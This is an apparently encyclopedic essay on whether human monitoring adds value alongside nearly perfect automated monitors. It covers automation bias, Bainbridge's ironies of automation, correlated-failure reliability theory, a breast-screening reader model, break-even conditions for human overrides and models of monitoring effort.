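# Whether people must keep monitoring when automated monitoring is nearly perfect

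## What it means for a machine to back up a human monitor

In many workplaces, a person and a machine monitor the same process, and the machine signals when it detects a problem. Pilots have warning systems, operators of power stations and chemical plants have alarms, and radiologists read scans that software has also analyzed. The person usually keeps monitoring however good the machine becomes, on the assumption that two monitors are safer than one. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have doubted this since the early 1980s. They argue that the machine changes how the person monitors, so the two miss the same problems more often than would be expected from their separate records.

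Suppose an operator in a chemical plant watches a row of gauges and must act when a needle enters its red zone. Out of a thousand faults over the years, the operator catches 900 without help. The company then installs an alarm that catches 990 out of a thousand and misses ten. If the operator still watches the gauges as before, and those ten faults are no harder to see than the rest, the operator will catch nine of them and the plant will miss one fault in a thousand. If the operator has come to look up only when the alarm sounds, the plant will miss all ten, and the operator will add nothing to what the alarm catches. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes experiments that gave students a similar task, some with an automated monitor and some without.

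### The terms

Redundancy means having a second component that can do the same job, such as a spare pump, so that the system fails only if both fail. The value of redundancy depends on independence, which means that one component's failure on a case doesn't change the other's chance of failing on it. Two alarms may come close to independence if they read separate sensors, but not if they share one, since a broken sensor disables both.

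A monitor can make two kinds of error. It makes a miss when it fails to signal a real problem, such as an overheating tank, and a false alarm when it signals a problem that isn't there. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes an airliner whose stall warning went off during take-off, although its airspeed and attitude were normal. The crew braked, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Reliability is the share of cases in which the monitor is right, so an alarm that is right on 99 of 100 readings is 99 per cent reliable. This figure can overstate how good a monitor is when faults are rare. If one reading in a thousand shows a fault, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

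People who monitor with a machine as backup can make two kinds of error that a person working alone could not. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not signal it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong signal even though better information was available. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of an incorrect instruction in an electronic checklist, while the cockpit instruments show that the other engine is on fire.

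Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice in place of one's own checking, as when a driver turns where the navigation system directs without reading the road sign. It produces both kinds of error. The term goes back to work at NASA in the 1990s. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) applied it to the errors themselves, whereas more recent work such as *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) applies it to the tendency behind them. The later usage is more convenient because a person can have the tendency but make no error until the machine fails. Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that contrary evidence must have been within the person's reach, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction does not show automation bias if nothing on the panel contradicts it.

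Complacency means checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, and missing its failures as a result. An operator who is told to check the gauges every five minutes, but checks them twice an hour because the alarm has not failed in a year, is complacent by that standard. Without a standard, there is no basis for calling the operator complacent, since rarely checking a machine that rarely fails may be a sensible use of time.

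### Four arrangements and two questions

People and machines can divide the work of monitoring in four ways. A person may monitor alone, with gauges and no alarm. A machine may monitor alone. For example, some hospitals have considered software that takes patients off the radiology list when it finds nothing abnormal in an X-ray, without any clinician seeing the image. A machine may advise a person, who then decides, as with the plant alarm. Or the machine may decide and act while a person can override it, as with an autopilot.

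A machine may advise a human operator, or it may act on its own unless the operator overrides it. These arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the machine only advises, an inattentive operator can fail to act on a correct warning, and the pair may do worse than the machine alone. If the machine acts unless stopped, the operator's inattention doesn't change its performance, and the harm comes from wrong interventions.

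Whether the combination of person and machine "works" depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the person alone shows whether the machine helps, and comparing it with the machine alone shows whether the person does. The combination can do better than the person but worse than the machine. In the earlier example of a thousand faults, the operator alone catches 900 and the alarm alone catches 990. If the operator, who makes the final decision, notices five of the ten faults that the alarm misses but wrongly dismisses 20 of its 990 correct warnings, together they catch 975. That is 75 more than the operator would catch alone, but 15 fewer than the alarm would.

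That result depends on two rates. The rescue rate is the share of the machine's errors that the person catches and corrects, here five out of ten. The wrong-override rate is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the person changes to wrong ones, here 20 out of 990, or about 2 per cent. The person adds more errors than they correct, even though the wrong-override rate is low, because the machine is right far more often than it is wrong. The pair therefore falls short of complementarity, which is what researchers call it when a person and a machine together do better than either would alone.

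The example covers only missed faults. An alarm may miss almost nothing because it sounds at the slightest irregularity. An operator who dismisses the false alarms can then be very useful, even without ever finding a fault the alarm missed. Whether a person helps a near-perfect machine therefore depends on which errors the machine still makes and which of them matter.

### The argument in steps

The case against treating the person and the machine as two separate safeguards runs as follows.

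1. A second monitor removes as many misses as its own record promises only if its failures are independent of the first monitor's failures.
2. A person who knows that a machine is watching checks differently from a person who watches alone. The person looks less often, or looks mainly where the machine points.
3. The checking falls most when the machine is silent, and every fault that the machine misses is a fault on which it is silent.
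4. So the person's record from working alone does not carry over to the faults that the machine misses, and nobody can find the reliability of the pair by adding the person's reliability to the machine's.

Step 1 is a matter of probability, and engineers don't dispute it. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) gives the standard example: two components that each fail one time in ten will fail together only one time in a hundred, if their failures are independent. The paper notes that people no longer meet this condition when they know someone else is doing the same task. It considers two people, who can each influence the other. When a person is paired with a machine, only the person is influenced, because an alarm works the same whether or not anyone sits beside it. This makes the dependence easier to study, because an experimenter can add or remove the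 machine and see what happens to the person.

The argument depends on steps 2 and 3, which are claims about behaviour and are not obviously true. An operator freed from routine watching by the alarm could look instead for the faults that alarms handle badly, and the pair would then do better than two independent monitors. The steps also do not imply that the person contributes nothing. Much of the benefit survives if checking drops by a third, but very little does if checking almost stops. The conclusion in step 4 is that we can find out how much the person contributes only by observing people who work with the machine.

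### Where the argument comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page article on process control, is the best-known source on this subject. It begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Two tasks generally remain: checking that the automatic system works, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it does not.

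Bainbridge drew on older studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so an automatic alarm must detect rare faults. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, but Bainbridge expected that an operator would not closely watch a system that had run acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does little to help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Displaying the correct range for each variable on a screen does not solve the problem either, because the operator has just as little reason to watch the screen. A computer that can work out the correct range could also check whether the variable is within it.

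Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. The company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing so. Because a computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than any person can follow, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only decide whether they seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement may not be a reliable check on them.

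This second complaint goes further than the argument in steps, but it applies to fewer cases. An operator beside a row of gauges can check an alarm with one look at the needle, so the only issue is whether the operator looks. When a machine's decision takes longer to verify than to make, even a fully attentive operator has difficulty, and more diligence won't help. Bainbridge reasoned from experience in process plants and a handful of earlier studies, and did not measure how much less operators check once a good machine is installed.

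Wiener and Curry had already remarked in 1980 that it was almost obligatory for papers on automation to say that people must stand by as flexible supervisors in case the automatic devices break down, and that people are poor at monitoring. Bainbridge added the idea that successful automation makes the problem worse. Later researchers call this the automation conundrum. The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes it this way: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

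In the 1990s, the NASA group of Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied aids that detect problems and recommend what to do about them. Bainbridge had written mainly about automatic systems that control a process while a person stands by. Designers of the aids hoped that the person and the aid would form a "high-performing team" with greater powers of observation than either had alone. Mosier and colleagues wrote that, in practice, the aid often cuts short how even very experienced people gather information and decide, because they take its cue instead of searching for evidence. This can happen without boredom. A busy pilot may stop checking because the aid has just supplied an answer, so a remedy that works for Bainbridge's operator, who stops watching because nothing happens, may not work for the pilot.

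### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that a human monitor is necessary can mean that the person reduces errors, that someone must be able to recover the system when the machine breaks down, or that someone must bear responsibility for the outcome. People who defend one of these claims often rely on reasons that support another.

A person is necessary for reducing errors if the person and machine together make fewer than the machine alone. We can expect that some errors will always remain for a person to catch because, as Skitka points out, designers cannot program an aid for every contingency. Skitka gives the example of a car computer that tells the driver to pull over and inspect the engine regardless of whether the neighbourhood is safe. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* calls such algorithms brittle because they leave out some relevant conditions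 and can then produce misleading suggestions. This shows that a person could help, but not that someone who has watched the machine succeed for months will be looking at the right moment, or that their rescues will outnumber their wrong overrides.

Recovery is needed when a machine stops working, or works so badly that someone must replace it. A National Academies volume on air traffic control gives this need as a reason for keeping a human controller, because nobody can ensure that a complex system never fails, and automation is especially poor at detecting and handling its own failures. Health workers and others who took part in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI in health care, worried that clinical services would come to depend on software whose work no remaining staff member could do.

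Continuous monitoring is a poor way to prepare a person to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge observed that manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may take over as a beginner, just when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant; manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. These points favour regular practice, on the plant or on a simulator, over continuous watching. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. No standby operator can respond fast enough to failures that unfold within seconds. For these, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, and held that if engineers could not provide one and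 the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

Responsibility does not depend on the number of errors in the same way. Wiener and Curry thought an airliner without a crew was technically conceivable but would be socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future. Passengers may want a pilot aboard who shares their fate and answers for the flight, whatever the accident rate. Jovchevski and colleagues place the duty on the operator. They consider an operator who never consults the available evidence plausibly negligent. An operator who sees contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway has, in their view, given up a duty to exercise human judgement where the stakes are high.

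A person can have such a duty only if they can carry it out. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that arise because an employer has given the operator an unreasonable workload or too little time to verify anything. Bainbridge described the job of someone who only monitors as very boring and very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities it requires. An organisation that puts a person in that position has someone to blame when the machine fails, but that person may have been unable to prevent the failure.

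## Reliability theory: what a second monitor adds when failures are linked

When two monitors fail independently, engineers multiply their failure rates to find how often both will fail. If an alarm misses 1 per cent of faults and an operator misses 5 per cent, both miss 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of them, or five in 10,000.

This product rule holds only if the operator misses 5 per cent of the faults that the alarm misses. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 faults are hard to detect, perhaps because the reading drifts slowly. The alarm misses 91 of the hard faults and nine of the others, so it still misses 1 per cent overall. The operator misses 32 per cent of the hard faults and 2 per cent of the others, so the operator's overall rate is still 5 per cent. Even if the operator and the alarm do not influence each other, the operator will miss about 29 of the 100 faults that the alarm misses. The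 pair therefore fails about six times as often as the product rule predicts.

The general formula has a correction for this:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from one kind of case to another. In the example it is about 0.0024, nearly five times the product of the two overall miss rates. It can also be negative, as it would be if the operator missed only 2 per cent of the hard faults and enough of the others to keep the total at 5 per cent. Only two or three faults in 10,000 would then be missed by both.

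Researchers still use the product rule for people working with AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends judging an AI system by how often the person and the system both miss a hazard. It projects that a person who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI that finds 60 per cent will together miss 8 per cent, which is 20 per cent of 40 per cent. The paper says the errors should be weakly correlated, but the 8 per cent figure assumes they are uncorrelated. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes a similar assumption in a proof and notes that it is common in this field. It describes the assumption as most plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are few and scattered, and warns that it can fail if the person and the model have trouble with the same groups or images. With a near-perfect machine, the cases that matter are the few it gets wrong,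 and there is little reason to expect those to be easy for the person.

### Why components fail together without influencing each other

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates linked failures with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and needs only one. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail than its overall record suggests. Engineers often allow for this with a "beta factor", the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. In the data Littlewood cites, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. Suppose a system has three components, needs two of them to work, and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands. With a realistic allowance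 for common causes, the limit is about five.

Littlewood also questioned whether the beta factor stays the same as components improve. Engineers might remove the faults peculiar to each component but leave the shared ones, so that a growing proportion of the remaining failures would be joint. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. If that proportion does grow, a backup prevents a smaller share of the main component's failures as that component approaches perfection.

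The fullest theory of linked failures comes from software. A program has no parts that wear out, so a second copy fails on the same inputs as the first. Engineers therefore had separate teams write different versions of a program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee's NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed why the versions should not be expected to fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

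Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Each input has a difficulty, which is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, the probability that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

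The product rule gives only the squared average and leaves out the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. So in any realistic problem, separately written programs will fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small invented example. A program receives five possible inputs. One of them makes up 99 per cent of use, and no version of the program fails on it. The other four are rare, and the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on them ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen version fails on 0.58 per cent of demands, so by the product rule two versions would both fail on about 0.003 per cent. The true figure is 0.37 per cent, about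 110 times as high. When one version fails, the other has a 64 per cent chance of failing too. A near-perfect monitor may well have a similar record, with no errors on ordinary cases and all its errors on a few unusual ones.

Experiments with real programs showed the same dependence, but they also showed that backups help. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases each. Littlewood and colleagues report that the versions failed together far too often for their failures to be plausibly independent. Yet when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were worse than some single versions, so the average was a poor guide to any particular group.

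In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than the product rule predicts. Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could yet justify assuming this for a real system.

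A person and a machine differ more than two programs do, and this is the best theoretical reason for pairing them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses people who review software built by AI, predicts that a human reviewer and an AI model will share fewer errors than two AI models would. It cites experiments in which images altered to fool one classifier reliably fooled others too, but affected people only under severe time limits, and then much less. But the paper holds that the independence of a given reviewer from a given machine has to be measured, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy it.

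Engineers can still multiply probabilities in one case. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) used Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station as their model, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and will presumably fail sometimes. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby proved that the two will fail together no more often than the main system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. The proof works because whether the backup's design has a flaw does not depend on which demand arrives, so there is no set of hard cases for the two systems to share.

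Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extended the result to a "quasi-perfect" backup, one so reliable that it will probably never fail in its working life. For a reactor system that faces two demands a year for 50 years, this means failing on about one in 10,000 demands. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the backup meets that standard, and the main system fails on 5 per cent of demands, their formula gives a probability of at most about six in 10,000 that both will fail on a given demand.

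The proof of this formula requires that flaws in one system leave the failure rate of the other unchanged. The formula therefore does not apply when the main system is a person who relies on an alarm from the near-perfect machine as a backup, because a flaw that silences the alarm also makes the person more likely to miss the fault. The result is a better argument for adding a second, very simple machine than for adding a person.

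### A model of a person who sees the machine's output

A person working with a machine usually sees its answer, unlike two programs in a diverse system, which do not see each other's. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this situation in breast cancer screening, where a specialist, known as a reader, examines X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious features. The software makes no diagnosis, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

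Strigini and colleagues first considered a model close to the product rule, in which the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the software's marks and gives every marked feature the same attention as the features they found unaided. A cancer goes undetected only if the reader and the software both overlook it, and the covariance correction applies. The reader must then decide, without backup, whether each detected feature is cancer.

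They doubted that readers work this way. Nothing in a clinic forces a reader to study the films before looking at the marks. Readers may not separate finding a feature from judging it, and may judge a feature differently if the software found it. So the paper adopts a second model, with no assumptions about how the reader uses the marks. It divides the cases according to whether the machine was right:

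P(reader fails) = P(fails given machine right) × P(machine right) + P(fails given machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

The machine is "right" if it marks the features that indicate cancer. Because some cancers are harder to see than others, Strigini and colleagues apply the formula separately to each class of case and combine the results. Their example has an easy class and a difficult one, with invented numbers whose size they describe as realistic.

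| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in normal use | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the machine is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the machine is wrong | 18% | 90% |

For easy cancers, the reader's failure rate is 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07, or about 0.143. For difficult ones, it is 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41, or 0.605. In normal use, where 90 per cent of cancers are easy and 10 per cent are difficult, the overall rate is 0.189, so readers miss 189 cancers in 1,000. In a trial where 20 per cent of the cancers were difficult, the same readers with the same software would miss 235 in 1,000. The trial figure would therefore overstate misses in normal use even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

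Now suppose that the designers can cut the machine's misses to a tenth in one class of case. Improving the machine on difficult cancers lowers the overall failure rate from 0.189 to 0.171, while improving it on easy cancers lowers the rate only to 0.187, even though easy cancers are nine times as common. Readers find most easy cancers with or without a mark, but on difficult cancers a correct mark cuts their misses from 90 to 40 per cent.

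Neither improvement achieves much, because readers miss some cancers even when the machine is right. If the machine never failed, readers would still miss 14 per cent of easy cancers and 40 per cent of difficult ones, or 166 in 1,000 overall. No improvement to the machine can bring the failure rate below that unless the readers change too. Of the 189 cancers missed in the original example, the machine had correctly marked 141. Better judgement by the reader might recover those, and so might a rule that a second reader must examine any marked case before the first can dismiss it.

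Strigini and colleagues measure the reader's dependence on the machine with an index, t(x), where x is a class of case:

t(x) = P(fails given machine wrong) − P(fails given machine right)

In the example, t is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.50 for difficult ones. It would be 1 if the reader were right exactly when the machine was, and 0 if the reader did equally well whether the machine was right or wrong. The failure rate in each class is the floor for that class plus t times the machine's miss rate. A designer therefore gains most by improving the machine on common cases where t is high.

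Averages do not show this pattern. The machine in the example misses 10.4 per cent of all cancers, and the average value of t is 0.086. Multiplying those two figures and adding the floor gives a predicted failure rate of 0.175, but the true rate is 0.189. The difference is another covariance, which arises because the machine fails most often on the cancers for which readers depend on it most.

A high t does not prove that the machine influences the reader. A reader who ignores the marks might miss 15 per cent of easy cancers and 60 per cent of difficult ones. Because the machine also fails more on difficult cancers, this reader would miss about 33 per cent of the cancers that the machine failed to mark, and only 18 per cent of those it marked. An investigator who did not separate easy from difficult cases would find a t of 0.15, even though the machine had no influence on the reader. For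 this reason Strigini and colleagues preferred to call t a "coherence index", a measure of how far the reader and the machine succeed and fail together.

We also can't tell from t how much the machine helps compared with having no machine. When the software leaves a cancer unmarked, a reader using it may be less likely to find the cancer than a reader without software, or may be more likely to find it after learning what the software tends to miss. To find out, researchers need to observe readers working without the software, as several breast screening trials have done.

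The calculations above also assume that readers behave the same way after the machine improves. Strigini and colleagues warned that readers who sense that the software has become more dependable may unconsciously pay less attention. Suppose the designers make the tenfold improvement on difficult cancers, and readers respond by missing 50 per cent of unmarked easy cancers instead of 18 per cent. The overall failure rate would then be 0.191, slightly higher than before.

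The paper gives a reason to expect little change in this setting. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people screened have cancer, and the software rarely misses one, so readers may see too few of its misses to notice that they have become rarer. That seems right about deliberate adjustment. But seeing so few misses also gives readers very little feedback about which cancers the software overlooks, and the paper's reasoning leaves open how much they already relied on the software before it improved. Strigini and colleagues trusted the model for small changes to the machine but thought large ones might alter the human part of the system.

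### When the power to override reduces errors

The screening software leaves every decision to the reader. For a machine that acts unless someone overrides it, the natural comparison is between the machine with a monitor and the machine alone. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine for a failure-detection task, based on how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how common failures are. Deciding whether to add a person to a machine instead requires the rescue rate and the wrong-override rate.

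The derivation that follows is original to this reference, though it needs only counting. Let m be the share of cases on which the machine is wrong, r the rescue rate and b the wrong-override rate. The machine alone makes errors on a share m of cases. The person corrects m × r of these and adds (1 − m) × b new ones. The person therefore reduces errors only if:

m × r > (1 − m) × b

This is Strigini and colleagues' formula in a different form, where b is the failure rate when the machine is right and 1 − r is the failure rate when it is wrong.

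For a near-perfect machine the condition is strict. If m = 0.001, the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases. In Skitka's study, students with an automated aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events that it failed to signal, which gives a rescue rate of 0.59. At that rate, b, the share of correct decisions that the person spoils, must stay below about 0.0006. In a million cases, the person would correct 590 of the machine's 1,000 errors and must spoil fewer than 590 of its 999,000 correct decisions, or about one in 1,700.

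| Machine is wrong | Errors corrected per million cases, if r = 0.59 | Wrong overrides that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 59,000 | 1 in 15 correct decisions |
| 1 time in 100 | 5,900 | 1 in 168 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 590 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 59 | 1 in about 17,000 |

The table probably overstates how much the person helps at the lower error rates. Skitka's aid failed to signal six of 100 events, and people may correct a smaller share of errors when the machine errs much less often. If r fell to 0.2 for the machine that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the person would add more errors than they removed by wrongly overriding more than about one in 5,000 correct decisions.

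Few studies report b directly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI advice failed to adopt correct advice on 3.9 per cent of the occasions when it could have helped them. This rate differs from b because it excludes questions the teams would have answered correctly anyway. If people wrongly override a machine at the same rate, b will be 3.9 per cent of the share of cases in which their own first answer is wrong. It will stay below 0.0006 only if that share is under about 1.5 per cent, so a person would have to be nearly as good as the machine before their overrides did more good than harm. This is only a rough indication, because answering quiz questions is very different from monitoring a plant.

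Making overrides rarer lowers b but may also lower r. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same kind of accounting to AI models that overrule other AI models. Requiring more agreement among the overruling models made overrides rarer but did not consistently raise the proportion that corrected an error. With more accurate helper models, this proportion was 84 per cent when seven of the eight outputs had to agree and 54 per cent when all eight did, although the unanimous overrides came from only five questions.

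Showing that b is low enough is also hard. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an engineer needs to see about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. By the same reasoning, an organisation would have to watch a person review about 7,700 correct decisions without overriding any of them to be equally confident that b is below 0.0006. Measuring r takes even longer, because a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases will produce only about 100 errors for the person to find in 100,000 cases.

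### Unequal costs, and people who can only add alarms

The rule so far counts all errors equally. In most monitoring a miss is worse than a false alarm, so suppose it is 100 times as bad. The result then depends on which errors the machine makes and which the person adds.

If the machine's errors are all misses and the person's wrong overrides are all false alarms, each rescue is worth 100 wrong overrides. With the same m and r as before, the person is worth having as long as b is below about 0.06, or one wrong override for every 17 correct machine decisions. A reasonably careful operator could meet that standard. If the machine's errors are all false alarms and the person's wrong overrides all dismiss real warnings, each wrong override cancels 100 rescues, and the limit on b falls to about 0.000006, or six in a million. The limit differs by a factor of 10,000 between these cases, although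 the machine is equally reliable in both.

An organisation can control which errors the operator adds by limiting what they may do. Suppose the operator can raise an alarm when the machine is silent but cannot cancel one the machine has raised. The pair then misses a fault only if both miss it, as in the textbook case of two components in parallel. Even a careless operator cannot increase the number of misses. The floor in the model of Strigini and colleagues also disappears, because it consists of cases in which the operator fails to act on a correct signal.

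The operator's added alarms can also do harm when they are false. Suppose that a million cases include 10,000 faults, and that the machine misses 1,000 of them and raises no false alarms. The operator catches 590 of the missed faults. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator can raise up to 59,000 false alarms before the harm exceeds the benefit. That is about 6 per cent of the 990,000 cases without a fault. The operator's wages would lower this limit, and so would any tendency among colleagues to stop responding to alarms that are usually false. An operator who catches only 5 per cent of the missed faults would justify about 5,000 false alarms, so allowing operators to add alarms does not make an inattentive one useful.

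The break-even rule does not fit tools that only highlight features, such as the breast screening software, because they make no decision that could stand without a reader. The rule would count the 10.4 per cent of cancers that the software fails to mark as the machine's errors, and every marked cancer that a reader misses as a wrong override. By that count, removing the readers would be better, since they miss 18.9 per cent. But the software avoids missing cancers partly by marking many harmless features, so a clinic that recalled every marked patient would recall a great many healthy people. For such tools, the useful comparison is between a reader with the software and a reader without it.

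### How people combine their own evidence with the machine's

The rescue and wrong-override rates depend partly on what information the person has that the machine lacks. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) discusses "broken leg" cases, in which a person correctly identifies an algorithm's error, and describes them as relatively uncommon. The name comes from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. An operator who overrides the machine only in such cases will have a very low b, but also a low r if most of the machine's errors are of another kind.

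*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that, in theory, a person who weighs all the evidence correctly always adds value on average, by picking out whatever is new in their own information. But the person's evidence usually overlaps with the machine's. An operator who sees a high temperature on a gauge and then hears an alarm may feel doubly sure, although both rely on the same sensor. When people make this mistake, which the paper calls correlation neglect, the AI does better alone once its capability passes a certain level. That level falls as the overlap grows, and where the overlap is severe, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more capable than the person.

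*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also considers how much weight people give to the AI's information, and finds that a more capable AI can make the person and AI together less accurate. When the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with the person's, a more capable AI gives the person more evidence to count twice. The paper compares two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. GPT-4o was more capable, and its evidence overlapped less with people's. It did better alone than with a person, while Llama-3.1-8b was on the borderline between doing better alone and doing better with a person.

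Both models describe how people combine two sets of evidence, and they take the quality of the person's own evidence as given. An operator who has stopped looking at the gauges has no evidence of their own, so learning to weigh the two sets correctly would not help.

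## Models of effort: why people check less when a machine checks too

Looking at gauges takes effort, and the better the alarm, the fewer faults it leaves for the operator to find, so an operator may stop looking without being lazy. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite studies in which people on long watches reported growing restlessness, fatigue, sleepiness and headaches. If watching is this unpleasant, how much people watch will depend on what they expect it to achieve.

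### A small model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a machine misses a share m of problems, and an operator chooses how much effort, e, to spend looking for them. At that effort the operator lets through a share exp(−k × e) of the problems that the machine missed. This share is 1 when the operator makes no effort, and each further unit of effort cuts it by the same proportion. The number k measures how productive the effort is. A missed problem costs V and a unit of effort costs c, so the expected cost per problem is:

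cost = V × m × exp(−k × e) + c × e

The operator does best to add effort until one more unit would save only as much as it costs, which happens when V × k × m × exp(−k × e) = c. Since m × exp(−k × e) is the share of problems that both the machine and the operator miss, the best effort gives:

P(both miss) = c / (V × k)

As long as the operator still checks, the joint miss rate does not depend on the machine's miss rate, m. If the machine improves, the operator checks less, by just enough to keep the joint miss rate the same. Once m falls below c / (V × k), even a little checking takes more effort than it is worth, so the operator stops and the joint miss rate equals m.

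Suppose c / (V × k) is 1 per cent. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the operator always let through one in ten of the machine's misses.

| Machine misses | Operator lets through | Both miss | Both miss if effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

When the machine's misses fall from 10 to 2 per cent, the operator cuts effort by 70 per cent, and the two together still miss 1 per cent of problems. An operator with no machine would also miss 1 per cent, but would have to work twice as hard as one whose machine misses 10 per cent. Adding that machine is still worthwhile because it reduces the combined loss from effort and misses by about 40 per cent, but all of that gain comes from saved effort rather than fewer missed problems.

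### How the cost of effort changes the result

The exact cancellation depends on the form chosen for effort, as a dispute about guards shows. After the attacks of September 2001, American authorities rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) summarises the reasons: a single cause may defeat all the guards together, people do less when they know that others are checking too (Sagan's "social shirking"), and people who feel safer take more risks. Norman adds that NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but the crash alone can't show that fewer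 would have found the mistake.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworked Sagan's example of guards who slacken as their number grows. In Sagan's version, one guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards are 84 per cent effective together, compared with 94 per cent if neither had slackened, and a third adds nothing. Bunn assumed instead that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, in which case the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn found no public data to show which assumption is right. He also pointed out that a larger force might be more willing to fight, since some guards said they would probably run from an attack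 because they felt hopelessly outgunned.

Both curves rise between one guard and two, the step most like adding a machine to a person. A machine should do better than a second guard because it does not check less when someone else is checking too.

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) built on Sagan's argument and found a general condition for when an extra monitor helps. In Cheng's model, each member of a team chooses how carefully to watch, and all of them suffer if a fault gets through. Everyone watches less carefully as the team grows. The team misses fewer faults only if the cost of preventing one more miss rises by more than 1 per cent when a person's miss rate falls by 1 per cent (an elasticity of marginal monitoring cost greater than 1).

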